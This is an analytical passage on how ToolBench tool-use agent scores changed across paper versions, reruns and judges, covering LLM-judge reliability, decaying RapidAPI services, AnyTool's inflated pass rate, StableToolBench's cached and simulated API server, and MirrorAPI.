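Qin and colleagues concluded that ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, performed almost as well as ChatGPT, which had produced its training examples. By ToolEval's measures, the table supports this. ToolLLaMA had the higher pass rate and ChatGPT the higher win rate. The difference in pass rate is about 20 of the 1,100 tasks, too small to rank the two models. However, ToolLLaMA depended much more on search, and without DFSDT its pass rate fell 11 points behind ChatGPT's.

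The zeros for Vicuna and Alpaca, two openly available chat models based on LLaMA, are puzzling. Even a useless agent should have passed some tasks if every unsolvable task passed automatically, and should have won or tied a few comparisons if the judge compared pairs of failed episodes. Perhaps these models never produced a valid call to Finish and received zeros without being judged. The July preprint also reported a pass rate of zero for both.

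The scores changed between the two versions of the paper. This table gives each version's pass rates with DFSDT, averaged over the test groups of each type.

| Agent and version | I1 (single tool) | I2 (same category) | I3 (same collection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2023 | 83.7 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| ChatGPT, revised | 60.0 | 73.3 | 62.0 |
| ToolLLaMA, July 2023 | 74.3 | 51.5 | 40.0 |
| ToolLLaMA, revised | 60.0 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

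ChatGPT's overall average fell by only about five points, from 69.6% to 64.8%, but single-tool tasks went from having the highest pass rates in July to the lowest in the revised results. Qin and colleagues still describe multi-tool instructions as harder. The new rules may explain much of the change. They count incomplete answers as failures, which would lower the high single-tool scores, and justified refusals as passes, which would raise scores most where tasks are often impossible. But the number of test tasks also grew, some APIs may have changed, and the team retrained ToolLLaMA on a newer base model with about ten times as many examples.

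The retriever's effect also reversed. In July, replacing the oracle APIs with retrieved ones lowered ToolLLaMA's average pass rate from 61.0% to 57.2%. The slight rise described in the previous section appeared only with the revised evaluator. This makes it more likely that the rise came from the scoring rather than from better APIs, although the retraining prevents a clean comparison.

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by scoring the project's published ToolLLaMA episodes with the July definition, using words such as "sorry" to filter out refusals. The average pass rate was 49%, against the 66.7% that Qin and colleagues had reported. On the I3 tasks it was 17%, against 66.0%. If these were the same episodes, about half of the I3 tasks had passed without a final answer that the filter accepted. Chen and colleagues caution that the published episodes may be a different version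 from those in the paper, or that the evaluation settings may have differed. A keyword filter can also reject a useful answer that includes an apology for one missing detail. Even so, the 49-point gap suggests that many of the reported passes on the I3 tasks were refusals or partial answers.

### The check against human annotators

Qin and colleagues compared the revised evaluator's verdicts with those of human annotators. They sampled 300 test instructions for each of four agents: ChatGPT with ReAct, and ChatGPT, ToolLLaMA and GPT-4 with DFSDT. Annotators judged whether the three DFSDT agents' episodes passed, and chose winners between ChatGPT's ReAct and DFSDT episodes. The ChatGPT evaluator agreed with the annotators 87.1% of the time on passes and 80.3% of the time on wins.

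Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most episodes passed. The three DFSDT agents had an average pass rate of 67.5%. If the annotators also passed that share, two graders labeling at random in those proportions would agree about 56% of the time. The observed 87.1% is about 70% of the way from that level to perfect agreement. This is a good result for a 2023 judge, and much better than one might have expected from the failures on mathematics questions in the first section.

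ChatGPT's agreement with the annotators is less reassuring for close comparisons. A disagreement rate of 12.9% would mean about 140 disputed verdicts in 1,100 tasks, while ToolLLaMA and ChatGPT were only about 20 tasks apart. The disputed verdicts might cancel out, but the study does not report agreement for each agent or whether ChatGPT was too lenient or too strict. This matters because ChatGPT was grading its own episodes and those of a model trained on its output, and some judge models tend to favour their own answers. The annotators also did not judge whether any ReAct episodes passed, so the ReAct half of each comparison with DFSDT is unchecked.

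The July preprint had used a different test, which covered only the win rate. Annotators compared pairs of episodes for 600 instructions, with four annotations for each pair. Qin and colleagues reported a correlation of 75.8% between ChatGPT and the annotators, and found that ChatGPT's repeated verdicts varied slightly less than people's (3.47% against 3.97%). The annotators agreed with ChatGPT 80.2% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (83.5%).

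That level was not very high. The disagreements among human experts surprised Qin and colleagues, who wrote in the final paper that fair evaluation of tool use still had "a long way to go".

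## Why ToolBench scores could not be reproduced in early 2024

A few months after the revised ToolBench results appeared, Guo and colleagues tried to reproduce some of them. Using the project's published configuration, they ran ChatGPT and ToolLLaMA on the 200 I1-Inst. tasks, with ReAct and with DFSDT. (They label the methods CoT, for chain of thought, and DFS, but compare their results with the published figures for ReAct and DFSDT.) All four pass rates were lower than the published ones.

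| Agent | Published pass rate | Rerun | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ReAct | 41.5 | 35.2 | −15% |
| ChatGPT, DFSDT | 54.5 | 53.2 | −2% |
| ToolLLaMA, ReAct | 25.0 | 15.0 | −40% |
| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT | 57.0 | 34.0 | −40% |

Guo and colleagues print a fall of 32.5% for ChatGPT with ReAct, but their own two figures give 15%.

The scores did not all drop by the same proportion, and the ranking of the agents changed. ToolLLaMA with DFSDT went from 2.5 points ahead of ChatGPT to 19.2 points behind. On this group of tasks at least, the rerun does not support the original finding that a small open model could nearly match ChatGPT. Guo and colleagues do not explain why ToolLLaMA's score fell so much more. It was trained on episodes that succeeded in 2023, so it may have been bad at handling APIs that no longer responded.

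A rerun in 2024 differed from the original in at least two ways. The web services had changed, and the judge had to grade everything again. Guo and colleagues examined these differences separately.

### How many APIs still worked

Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write one call for each of the 16,464 APIs, based on the API's documentation. They sent the calls with an ordinary ToolBench key and sorted the replies by keyword. All the APIs had passed the 2023 filter, but 7,311 calls (44.4%) succeeded, 8,095 (49.2%) failed because the API was unavailable and 1,058 (6.4%) failed authorisation.

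| Result of the call | APIs | Share of all APIs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Parsing error | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| Could not connect | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4% |
| Parameter change | 591 | 3.6% |
| Not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Other error | 248 | 1.5% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the parsing errors, the largest group of failures, to faults in how ToolBench had processed its local copy of the API documentation, not to the web services themselves. They later fixed these errors. The 44.4% figure therefore fairly describes what an agent encountered but exaggerates how far RapidAPI had decayed. The other failures affected 4,906 APIs, or 29.8% of the catalogue. Some of the APIs behind the parsing errors may also have been dead, so the true share of lost services is somewhere between 30% and 56%. It is also unclear when the parsing errors began. If they were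 already present in 2023, they can't explain why the scores fell afterwards.

The keyword rules make the smaller categories approximate. "Not found" includes replies that mention an internal error, which may last only minutes. "Parameter change" includes any error message with the word "parameter", so a badly written call from GPT-4 Turbo could be counted there even if the API had not changed. A reply counted as a success if its error field was empty and it contained none of the keywords, so a notice that a service had closed could be counted as a success.

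### How a researcher loses access to an API

An agent sees an error message in each of the following cases, but the researcher can fix only some of them.

| What happened | What the caller typically receives | What the researcher can do | Likely category in the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner withdrew the API | A "not found" message | Find a replacement | Not found |
| The owner changed the required parameters | A complaint about a parameter | Correct the stored documentation | Parameter change |
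| The API now needs a paid plan or the owner's approval | A message about the subscription | Pay or apply | Not authorised |
| The account used up its quota or sent calls too quickly | A message about a limit | Wait or pay | Could not connect, if the reply mentions a rate limit |
| The key expired or the owner blocked the user | A refusal of the credentials | Get a new key | Not authorised |
| The server is down | A timeout | Wait | Could not connect |

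A change to the response format is harder to notice. The call still succeeds, but the agent may look for a field that no longer exists.

Payment is a particular problem because RapidAPI sells access tool by tool. (ToolBench uses "tool" for what RapidAPI calls an API.) According to RapidAPI's *Subscription Plans & Pricing*, free tools need no credit card, "freemium" tools have a limited free tier but still require a card, and paid tools require a card and a paid plan. In its freemium example, the first 500 requests each month are free and each further request costs one cent, so 600 requests cost a dollar. That costs little for one tool, but ToolBench has 3,451 tools, and its users have to manage a separate subscription for each one they use.

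RapidAPI's *Hub Listing* describes how owners can control these plans. They can set a hard quota, after which calls fail until the next period, or a soft quota, after which further calls incur a fee. They can reserve particular functions for subscribers on a higher plan, and everyone else gets the error "This endpoint is disabled for your subscription". They can also approve subscribers individually or offer private plans by invitation.

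When an API's owner changes a subscription plan, the new terms apply only to new subscribers. Two research groups could therefore send the same call on the same day, and one would receive data while the other was asked to pay. The ToolBench team subscribed early, so it may have kept free access that newcomers could no longer get.

Approved users could avoid most of this by using the ToolBench team's server, which required only a ToolBench key. According to the project documentation on Ecosyste.ms, researchers could also use their own RapidAPI accounts, but then they had to handle the subscriptions themselves. The shared server made the benchmark much easier to run, but it also made many groups' results depend on one team's machine and subscriptions.

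In August 2024 the team moved the server to a new address, told users to update their code, and offered the server's code to anyone who wanted to run it locally. On 2 September a user named polkalian (2024) reported in *Get refused connecting to the toolbench server* that the server was refusing connections. A project contributor replied the next day that it was working again, but polkalian then got timeouts from the address released that week. The contributor gave out a third address and promised to maintain it for a long time. Another user later had trouble with that address too, partly because of a formatting mistake in their request. After correcting it, they got what they called the "familiar problem" of an "Unsubscribed error". The discussion ends without an explanation of that error.

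The company behind the marketplace was also in difficulty. Rapid's founder stepped down as chief executive in April 2023, shortly before the ToolBench release, and within weeks layoffs had cut the staff by 82%, according to EMEA Tribune's *Nokia acquires Rapid, the API company once valued at $1B*. Nothing connects the layoffs to the failures Guo and colleagues found, since individual owners run the APIs. Nokia completed its purchase of Rapid, including the research and development unit, on 13 November 2024, according to its *Acquisitions and divestments*. It presented the deal as a way for telecom operators to make money from their 4G and 5G networks. In February 2025 Nokia (2025) still called Rapid the world's largest public API hub and again stressed its use to operators. The marketplace appears to have survived the sale, since Slashdot's *Nokia API Hub Description* lists it under its new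 name at the old RapidAPI site, but any particular API from 2023 may no longer work or be free.

### Why failing APIs can push a score up or down

To measure how API failures affected scores, Guo and colleagues randomly disabled 10%, 20% or 50% of the tools that still had working APIs. A call to a disabled tool returned a fixed message that it "did not return any useful information". The agents attempted the I1-Inst. tasks, and Guo and colleagues graded each set of episodes three times and averaged the results. Scores fell considerably as they disabled more tools.

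This is the clearest evidence that API failures alone can change a result, because everything else stayed the same. The researchers used their own score, the solvable pass rate (SoPR), instead of ToolEval's pass rate. SoPR covers a fixed set of solvable tasks and depends only on whether the answer solves the task. An agent gets no credit for honestly reporting a failure, so the score naturally falls when tools disappear. ToolEval's rules pass unsolvable tasks and some refusals, so API failures could raise or lower its pass rate.

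Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 solvable tasks. Then the APIs for 20 of the tasks shut down, which makes those tasks unsolvable. The agent had solved ten of them, so it now solves 40 tasks. If the judge recognises that the 20 tasks are unsolvable, they all pass automatically and the score rises to 60%. If the judge looks only at the API descriptions, the APIs still seem usable, so it labels the tasks solvable but unsolved and the score falls to 40%. Only the second score matches the user's experience, because the agent solves 40 tasks in both cases.

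Under the rules printed in the ToolBench paper, an agent also passes if every API is down and it gives up after trying them all. But if only one of three APIs is down and the other two return valid data, an answer without the missing part is incomplete and fails.

A researcher therefore can't correct an old pass rate by subtracting a percentage for dead APIs, because even the direction of the correction is unknown. All four scores fell in the reruns, which suggests that the losses outweighed the gains on those tasks. This may not hold for the multi-tool tasks, for which Guo and colleagues did not publish reruns of the original pass rate.

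### The same tasks, graded six times

The judge could also have changed. On 4 February 2024, Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT on the I1-Inst. tasks three times with ReAct and three times with DFSDT. Each time, they recorded how the GPT-3.5 judge labelled the 200 tasks and the 200 answers.

| Run | Tasks judged unsolvable | Tasks judged unsure | Answers judged solved | Answers judged unsure | Pass rate | Win rate |
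|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct 1 | 23 | 9 | 19 | 11 | 33.0 | 50.0 |
| ReAct 2 | 29 | 6 | 16 | 10 | 31.5 | 46.5 |
| ReAct 3 | 40 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 37.5 | 53.0 |
| DFSDT 1 | 68 | 16 | 17 | 16 | 50.5 | 54.0 |
| DFSDT 2 | 59 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| DFSDT 3 | 54 | 14 | 22 | 21 | 55.0 | 56.0 |

In each run, the judge marked 16 to 22 answers as solved, or 8% to 11% of the tasks. The pass rates are three to six times as high.

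On the same 200 tasks, DFSDT's average pass rate was 16.7 points higher than ReAct's. In an average run, the judge labeled only 1.3 more answers as solved for DFSDT than for ReAct, a difference of less than one point. It also labeled about 30 more tasks as unsolvable. Each unsolvable task counts as a pass whatever the agent did, so those 30 labels could account for up to 15 of the 16.7 points. But the number of unsolvable tasks should not depend on the method, since both methods had the same tasks.

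This calculation is approximate. Some of the tasks labelled unsolvable might have passed anyway, and the counts do not quite match the pass rates. In the first ReAct run, the procedure that Guo and colleagues describe allows at most 62 passes, even if every unsure case counts as a pass, but the reported pass rate of 33.0% corresponds to 66. Perhaps the evaluator combined several votes in a way that the table does not show.

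Random variation probably doesn't fully explain the labels, because the two ranges (23 to 40 and 54 to 68) do not overlap. Something about the DFSDT runs seems to have made the judge more likely to label a task unsolvable. The agent's reports of failed APIs may have influenced the judge, since a longer search would produce more of them. Guo and colleagues do not identify the cause. DFSDT still scored higher when they later used a fixed set of solvable tasks, so the method does seem to help, but the pass rates in this test are poor evidence of that.

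The win rates were no steadier than the pass rates. Guo and colleagues compared every run with the first ReAct run, which scores 50.0 against itself. The third ReAct run scored 53.0, although it used the same model and method. The second DFSDT run scored 48.0, below the ReAct baseline, even though its pass rate was 13.5 points higher.

Guo and colleagues also compared several judges with labels from three human annotators. GPT-3.5 correctly judged whether a task was solvable for 65% of 100 tasks, whether an answer solved its task for 68% of 50 answers, and which of two episodes was better for 56% of 50 pairs. Qin and colleagues had reported much higher agreement, 87.1% for passes and 80.3% for wins, but they used different samples and took the majority of at least four verdicts, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. GPT-4 Turbo did much better than GPT-3.5 on solvability (80%)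 and pairs (78%). It judged 74% of the answers correctly, only three answers more than GPT-3.5, which is too small a difference to mean much in a sample of 50.

### AnyTool and a pass rate of 99%

In the same month, Du and colleagues pointed out a more basic problem with the automatic pass. Their agent, AnyTool, has to find its own APIs in the full RapidAPI catalogue, so they were interested in what happens when an agent finds the wrong ones. They write ToolBench's pass rate as

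*R* = (non-solvable + solved) / (non-solvable + solved + unsolved),

where each term is a number of tasks. The judge decides whether a task is solvable by looking at the APIs that the retriever selected. If the retriever selects nothing relevant, the judge calls the task non-solvable and the agent passes. A bad retriever can therefore score better than a good one, because a good one produces solvable tasks that the agent might fail.

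Du and colleagues tested this by giving each task randomly selected APIs. The GPT-4 judge labelled nearly all the tasks non-solvable, and the pass rate was 99.0%, far higher than any agent's in the original results. The flaw is most serious when agents choose their own APIs. With the oracle APIs, every agent has the same set, so an accurate judge would give them all the same number of passes from non-solvable tasks. The six runs by Guo and colleagues show that the GPT-3.5 judge did not do this.

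The revised protocol leaves out the solvability judgement:

*R* = solved / (solved + unsolved).

With this formula, an impossible task would always count against the agent, so Du and colleagues reviewed the tasks by hand and kept 632 of the 1,100, including only 38 of the 100 I3 tasks. They removed tasks that lacked essential information, such as a phone number, and tasks with invented parameters, such as web addresses that don't exist. They also removed tasks that named a specific API, which they considered unrealistic, and requests too broad to grade, such as one for popular films on a particular site.

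Pass rates were much lower under this protocol than in the original results. GPT-4 with DFSDT and the oracle APIs averaged 38.9%, down from 71.1%. The hand filter accounted for little of the drop. ToolLLaMA with ToolBench's retriever scored 20.4% by the new formula on all 1,100 tasks and 22.9% on the filtered tasks, while Qin and colleagues had reported 67.3% for the same combination. Most of the 40-odd-point difference must come from the loss of the automatic passes, the change of judge and the decay of the APIs, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

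The filter also did not cleanly separate possible tasks from impossible ones. The scores for each group imply that the judge accepted AnyTool's answers for roughly 29% of the 468 removed tasks, and answers from GPT-4 with ToolBench's retriever for 31%, assuming that similar runs produced both sets of figures. Some of these tasks may have been possible, since Du and colleagues removed certain tasks for being unrealistic or hard to grade. In other cases, the judge may have wrongly accepted an answer.

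Du and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators on 96.5% of I1-Inst. tasks, compared with 73.9% for GPT-3.5, which gave them reason to trust GPT-4 as a judge. Guo and colleagues found a similar 68% agreement for GPT-3.5, but only 74% for GPT-4 Turbo. The two groups used different versions of GPT-4 and different samples of answers, so relying on either group's number alone would be unwise.

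Even a small error rate matters for AnyTool, because the agent uses the judge while it works. After each attempt, GPT-4 checks whether the solution resolves the request. If it doesn't, AnyTool searches for more APIs and tries again, until GPT-4 accepts an answer or the agent reaches its limit. GPT-4 also grades the final result. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of bad answers, and attempts were independent, an agent with five attempts at a request it couldn't solve would get a bad answer accepted 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The other agents in the comparison did not have this feedback.

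AnyTool averaged 58.2% on the filtered tasks, 19.3 points above GPT-4 with the oracle APIs. Without the retries, its score on I2-Inst. fell from 58.9% to 19.6%, about half the 38.3% that GPT-4 with the oracle APIs scored on the same group. Retrying is a reasonable way to build an agent, and some of the gain surely comes from finding better APIs, but it is hard to say how much of AnyTool's lead would remain if a different judge graded the final answers.

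Du and colleagues also built AnyToolBench, a new set of 400 tasks. GPT-4 called the APIs first and wrote each request around the real responses, and the researchers checked that a reference solution resolved each one. This avoids many of the impossible requests found in ToolBench, but some requests are still strange. One task asks for the top songs on Spotify, the win-loss records of American football teams and a "hello world" placeholder text, all for a business presentation.

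Neither the hand filter nor the new formula deals with APIs that fail during a test. In an example from Du and colleagues, a user organising an animal rights charity event asks for a book recommendation and a random word that symbolises unity and empathy. AnyTool found a book, but the word API had reached its query limit. On a retry, AnyTool found another API, which returned "transcendental". Without a second attempt, the agent would have failed the task because of the first API's quota.

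## Cached and simulated APIs in StableToolBench, from March 2024

To deal with the failing APIs, Guo and colleagues put their own server between the agent and RapidAPI. The server reuses stored replies where it can, and a language model writes a plausible reply when the real service does not provide one. They released it in March 2024 as StableToolBench, along with a fixed list of solvable tasks and a stricter score. Agents still receive ToolBench's API descriptions and write their calls in the same format.

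### How the server answers a call

The "virtual API server" handles each call in up to four steps:

1. It searches a cache for an earlier reply to the same call. The cache key consists of the API's category, tool name, API name and arguments. If the server finds a match, it returns the stored reply and stops.
2. Otherwise, it sends the call to the real API and uses the reply if the call succeeds.
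3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply. Its prompt contains the API's documentation, the new call, and up to five earlier calls to the same API with their replies.
4. The server stores the new reply, real or simulated, so that the same call will get the same reply next time.

Because uncached calls still go to the real API first, results can depend on the date. An agent that asks for the weather in a city that isn't in the cache gets a real forecast while the service works and a simulated one after it shuts down. According to Guo and colleagues' documentation, the server reaches the real APIs through the ToolBench team's machine by default, so an outage there sends every uncached call to the simulator. *Divide-Then-Aggregate* (2025), which uses StableToolBench, reran its baselines in September and October 2024 because real APIs are time-sensitive.

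New replies also stay on the tester's machine. The public cache that Guo and colleagues keep on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, dates from 18 March 2024. Two groups testing the same new agent could therefore get different simulated replies to the same call.

The cache began with calls from ToolBench's training examples and released test runs. Guo and colleagues added calls from their own experiments up to 12 February 2024 and used keywords to remove most failed calls. This left 164,980 entries: 25,995 from the training examples, 2,393 from the test runs and 136,592 from the new experiments. The published counts do not separate real replies from simulated ones.

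Guo and colleagues ran eight agents and counted how many of their calls had a reply stored in the cache. The table shows the results for the four agents that used DFSDT.

| Agent | Starting cache | Intermediate cache | Final cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 11.6% | 34.5% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 11.7% | 35.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 11.4% | 34.5% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 11.8% | 34.5% | 77.8% |

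The intermediate cache had 91.6% of the final entries but covered only about a third of the calls, compared with about three quarters for the final cache. The last 8.4% of the entries therefore supplied more than half of the final cache's matches. Those entries probably came from earlier runs of the same agents on the same tasks. For an agent that Guo and colleagues never ran, coverage may be closer to a third than three quarters, and the simulator or the live APIs would have to answer the remaining calls. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the cache may work less well for new methods.

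A match also requires the same arguments, so a stored reply for "Paris" would not help an agent that writes "Paris, France". Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CodeTool*, found that even some calls identical to those in the original experiments had no stored reply. They dropped 185 of StableToolBench's tasks partly for this reason.

### How realistic the simulated replies are

The simulator prompts GPT-4 Turbo to act as an API server and write 100 to 200 words with "practical content". The reply must have a response field and an empty error field. If the example replies are mostly error messages, the model should use its own judgement and write something relevant instead.

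These instructions make it hard for the simulator to reject a bad call. If an agent leaves out a required parameter or asks about a product number that does not exist, a real API would normally return an error, and the agent could then correct the call. GPT-4 Turbo could mention the problem in its response text, but the prompt makes it more likely to supply data as if the call were valid. An agent can therefore complete a task on StableToolBench with calls that would fail on real APIs.

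Guo and colleagues tested the simulator's realism with what they called a Turing test. For 70 working APIs, they showed three annotators a real and a simulated reply to the same call. The annotators judged which reply looked more like a real API response, which followed the documented format better, and which better fulfilled the request. They often could not tell the replies apart, but when they picked one as more realistic, it was more often the simulated one. Separately, one person compared 50 simulated replies with the documentation and found 90% reasonable, 6% unreasonable and 4% uncertain.

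The simulated replies also varied. Guo and colleagues called each of 60 simulated APIs five times with different arguments, and only two APIs returned the same reply twice. For another 246 APIs, they converted real and simulated replies into vectors and found that the two sets covered a similar area.

None of these tests checked whether the simulated facts were true. Guo and colleagues consider this unnecessary because, if a user asks about today's weather, the simulator only needs to produce a reasonable temperature. That is defensible for testing whether an agent can choose an API, fill in its parameters and use the reply. But the simulator might invent a film when a fan asks about Hailee Steinfeld, and a judge could count the task as solved because the agent reported the API's reply correctly. The Turing test also used only working APIs, although the simulator is meant to replace APIs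 that no longer work.

### From 1,100 tasks to 765

Guo and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 to decide once whether each of the 1,100 tasks was solvable, instead of having the judge decide each time it graded an episode. They prompted the models to reject a task if it contained invalid information or lacked necessary details, and to accept it if the available tools were enough. The models read the task and the tool descriptions but did not call the APIs, so they could still accept a task with a plausible but invented product number.

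The paper requires "more than two" of the three models to accept a task, which means all three, but the documentation and project website describe a majority vote, which needs only two. The number of tasks kept, 765, also fits a majority vote better. On 100 human-labeled tasks, Gemini Pro judged solvability correctly 82% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 80% and Claude 2 71%. If two thirds of all the tasks were solvable, and the models erred independently and equally often on solvable and unsolvable tasks, a unanimous rule would keep about 350 tasks and a majority vote about 690.

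| Type of instruction | Original tasks | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 (single tool) | 600 | 474 | 79% |
| I2 (same category) | 400 | 230 | 58% |
| I3 (same collection) | 100 | 61 | 61% |
| Total | 1,100 | 765 | 70% |

The filter removed 30.5% of the tasks, close to the 32.7% that Iskander and colleagues' annotators had judged impossible with the supplied APIs, but it may not have removed the right ones. Under the same assumption of independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 87% of the time, misclassifying roughly 140 of the 1,100 tasks. But every agent is at least tested on the same list of tasks.

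### SoPR and SoWR

The solvable pass rate (SoPR) measures how many tasks on this list an agent solves. GPT-4 Turbo labels each answer Solved, Unsolved or Unsure, and for a group of *n* tasks the intended formula is almost certainly

SoPR = (solved + ½ × unsure) / *n*.

Guo and colleagues describe this slightly differently. They list the labels in the order Solved, Unsolved, Unsure and state that these "respectively contribute scores of 1, 0.5, and 0", which would give a definite failure more credit than a doubtful case. The project website and Lu and colleagues repeat this order.

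The published scores rule out the printed order in practice. ToolLLaMA with ReAct once scored 25.2% on the I2-Inst. tasks. If every failure had earned half a point, the judge must have labeled about half of the answers Unsure and none Solved to produce a score that low. In the 2024 grading tests of ToolBench, the judge labeled only 5% to 11% of answers Unsure. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) avoids the question by giving one point for Solved and zero for anything else.

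The solvable win rate (SoWR) compares an agent's episodes with those of GPT-3.5 using ReAct on the same 765 tasks. If only one of the two solves a task, it wins. Otherwise, GPT-4 Turbo judges the pair three times, and the most common verdict counts. Guo and colleagues describe only wins and losses, but *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) also reports ties, which it counts as half a win.

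### The 2024 results and a change of judge

Guo and colleagues ran the agents in February 2024. In the first version of their paper, they used gpt-4-turbo-preview as the judge. They later found that this model could give unstable verdicts, so in May they regraded the February results with a fixed snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09. In September they found faults in the code that ran ToolLLaMA and published new scores for it. The table gives the average SoPR over the six test groups.

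| Agent | First judge, ReAct | First judge, DFSDT | May judge, ReAct | May judge, DFSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 49.1 ± 1.0 | 68.1 ± 1.4 | 46.6 ± 1.3 | 63.0 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 52.1 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 0.7 | 48.8 ± 0.6 | 62.2 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 55.4 ± 0.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 | 48.2 ± 0.8 | 58.5 ± 1.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.8 ± 0.7 | 73.2 ± 1.1 | 53.1 ± 0.8 | 60.6 ± 1.3 |
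| ToolLLaMA | 38.9 ± 0.6 | 58.7 ± 1.1 | 33.9 ± 0.8 | 46.6 ± 1.7 |
| ToolLLaMA, corrected code | – | – | 48.2 ± 0.8 | 54.6 ± 1.3 |

The change of judge altered the ranking. With DFSDT, GPT-4 Turbo lost 12.6 points and the older GPT-3.5 lost 5.1, so GPT-4 Turbo went from 5.1 points ahead to 2.4 points behind. The revised paper still describes GPT-4 models as generally better than GPT-3.5, which is true of the new ReAct scores but not of the DFSDT ones.

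Guo and colleagues ran each agent once and graded the results three times, so the ± values measure only how much one judge's gradings varied. They do not include how much scores would change with another judge or another run of the agent.

How ToolLLaMA compared with the GPT models depended heavily on the code correction. In May, it scored 46.6% with DFSDT, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 63.0%. Qin and colleagues had found ToolLLaMA slightly ahead of ChatGPT in 2023. The correction cut the gap from 16.4 to 8.4 points. With ReAct, ToolLLaMA scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 after the correction and the same as GPT-4. If the same faults affected the earlier reruns of ToolBench, they could also explain part of ToolLLaMA's 40% drop there.

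GPT-4 Turbo with DFSDT won 70.2% of its comparisons in the May grading, against 64.7% for the older GPT-3.5 with DFSDT, even though GPT-3.5 had the higher SoPR. The documentation lists an average SoWR of 54.0% for the corrected ToolLLaMA with DFSDT, but its six group scores average 46.1%, so the printed average appears to be a mistake. The recalculated average is slightly below the 47.7% from before the correction.

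These scores also can't be compared directly with those of Qin and colleagues, because the tasks, the treatment of refusals, the judge and the source of the API replies all differ. ToolLLaMA's change from 66.7% in 2023 to 54.6% here therefore doesn't measure a loss of ability or the effect of dead APIs alone.

GPT-4 Turbo helped to choose StableToolBench's tasks, wrote API replies and graded the answers. It was also one of the agents under test, but the May SoPR results show no obvious bias towards its own answers.

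### What happens when APIs fail

Guo and colleagues repeated their earlier failure test with the new server, which sent calls to a disabled tool straight to the simulator. This time the test covered all six groups of tasks.

| Agent with DFSDT | None disabled | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 68.1 | 70.9 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 69.7 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 69.9 |
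| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.2 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 74.2 |

There is no downward trend, so the server protects average scores from the loss of APIs. This is unsurprising, since an agent whose API has failed now receives a useful reply instead of an error. The test does not show that the agent would have scored the same with the real APIs.

The test with disabled tools gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.5 points higher with 10% of the tools disabled than with none, though losing tools should not have helped. Guo and colleagues found similar differences when they changed the simulator. They ran it on two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, with two settings for the randomness of its output. The agent they tested, GPT-4 Turbo with DFSDT, scored between 73.2% and 77.3%, which they considered acceptable variation. Given these differences, a lead of three or four points from a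 single run is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

### MirrorAPI, a model trained to imitate APIs

Guo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the best long-term solution would be an open model trained to simulate APIs, because a commercial model could change while they were using it. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built such a model, MirrorAPI, in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available 7-billion-parameter model, on calls to RapidAPI and the replies.

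To collect the calls, the team crawled RapidAPI again and checked which APIs responded. They had a language model generate situations in which someone might use each API and then write calls to fit them, because asking for calls directly produced simple, repetitive ones. The team made 200 calls to each working API. They removed most of the failed calls but kept about 10,000 caused by missing or incorrect parameters, to train MirrorAPI to reject bad calls.

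GPT-4o then removed examples whose replies contradicted the documentation and wrote new ones, especially for APIs that had few. The cleaning probably helped training, but it also made the simulated APIs follow their documentation more closely than the real ones do. The final training set had 95,272 pairs of calls and replies from 7,437 APIs. Guo and colleagues do not report how many pairs GPT-4o wrote.

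MirrorAPI's training data also includes 44,440 explanations, written by OpenAI's o1-preview, of how an API might have produced a given reply. The model can write an explanation before its reply, but by default it replies directly, which worked better for successful calls to new APIs.

The test compared simulated replies with real ones. GPT-4o rated how well each simulated reply followed the documentation and the request, on a scale from 1 to 10. BLEU measured the reply's similarity to the real one from 0 to 100, based on overlapping wording. Each cell below gives the rating, then the BLEU score.

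| Type of call | GPT-4o | o1-preview | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New API, real call succeeded | 5.93 / 13.4 | 7.67 / 19.2 | 6.86 / 35.6 |
| New API, real call failed | 2.06 / 10.7 | 1.81 / 8.4 | 8.28 / 89.9 |
| API with many training examples | 4.58 / 10.0 | 6.11 / 12.1 | 8.76 / 74.2 |

The largest difference is on failed calls. The low ratings for GPT-4o and o1-preview suggest that, without training for this task, they often answered calls that the real API had rejected. MirrorAPI learned to return errors, and its high BLEU score on failed calls probably reflects how standard error messages are. It was much less faithful on successful calls to new APIs, whose data it could not learn from training on other services, and o1-preview received the higher rating there.

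A more useful test is whether agents score the same with simulated APIs as with real ones. StableToolBench's tasks were unsuitable because many of their APIs no longer worked, so Guo and colleagues generated new requests for working APIs. They removed unsolvable requests and any whose APIs failed during trial runs, which left 158. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA attempted these with the real APIs, with replies simulated by GPT-4o, and with replies simulated by MirrorAPI.

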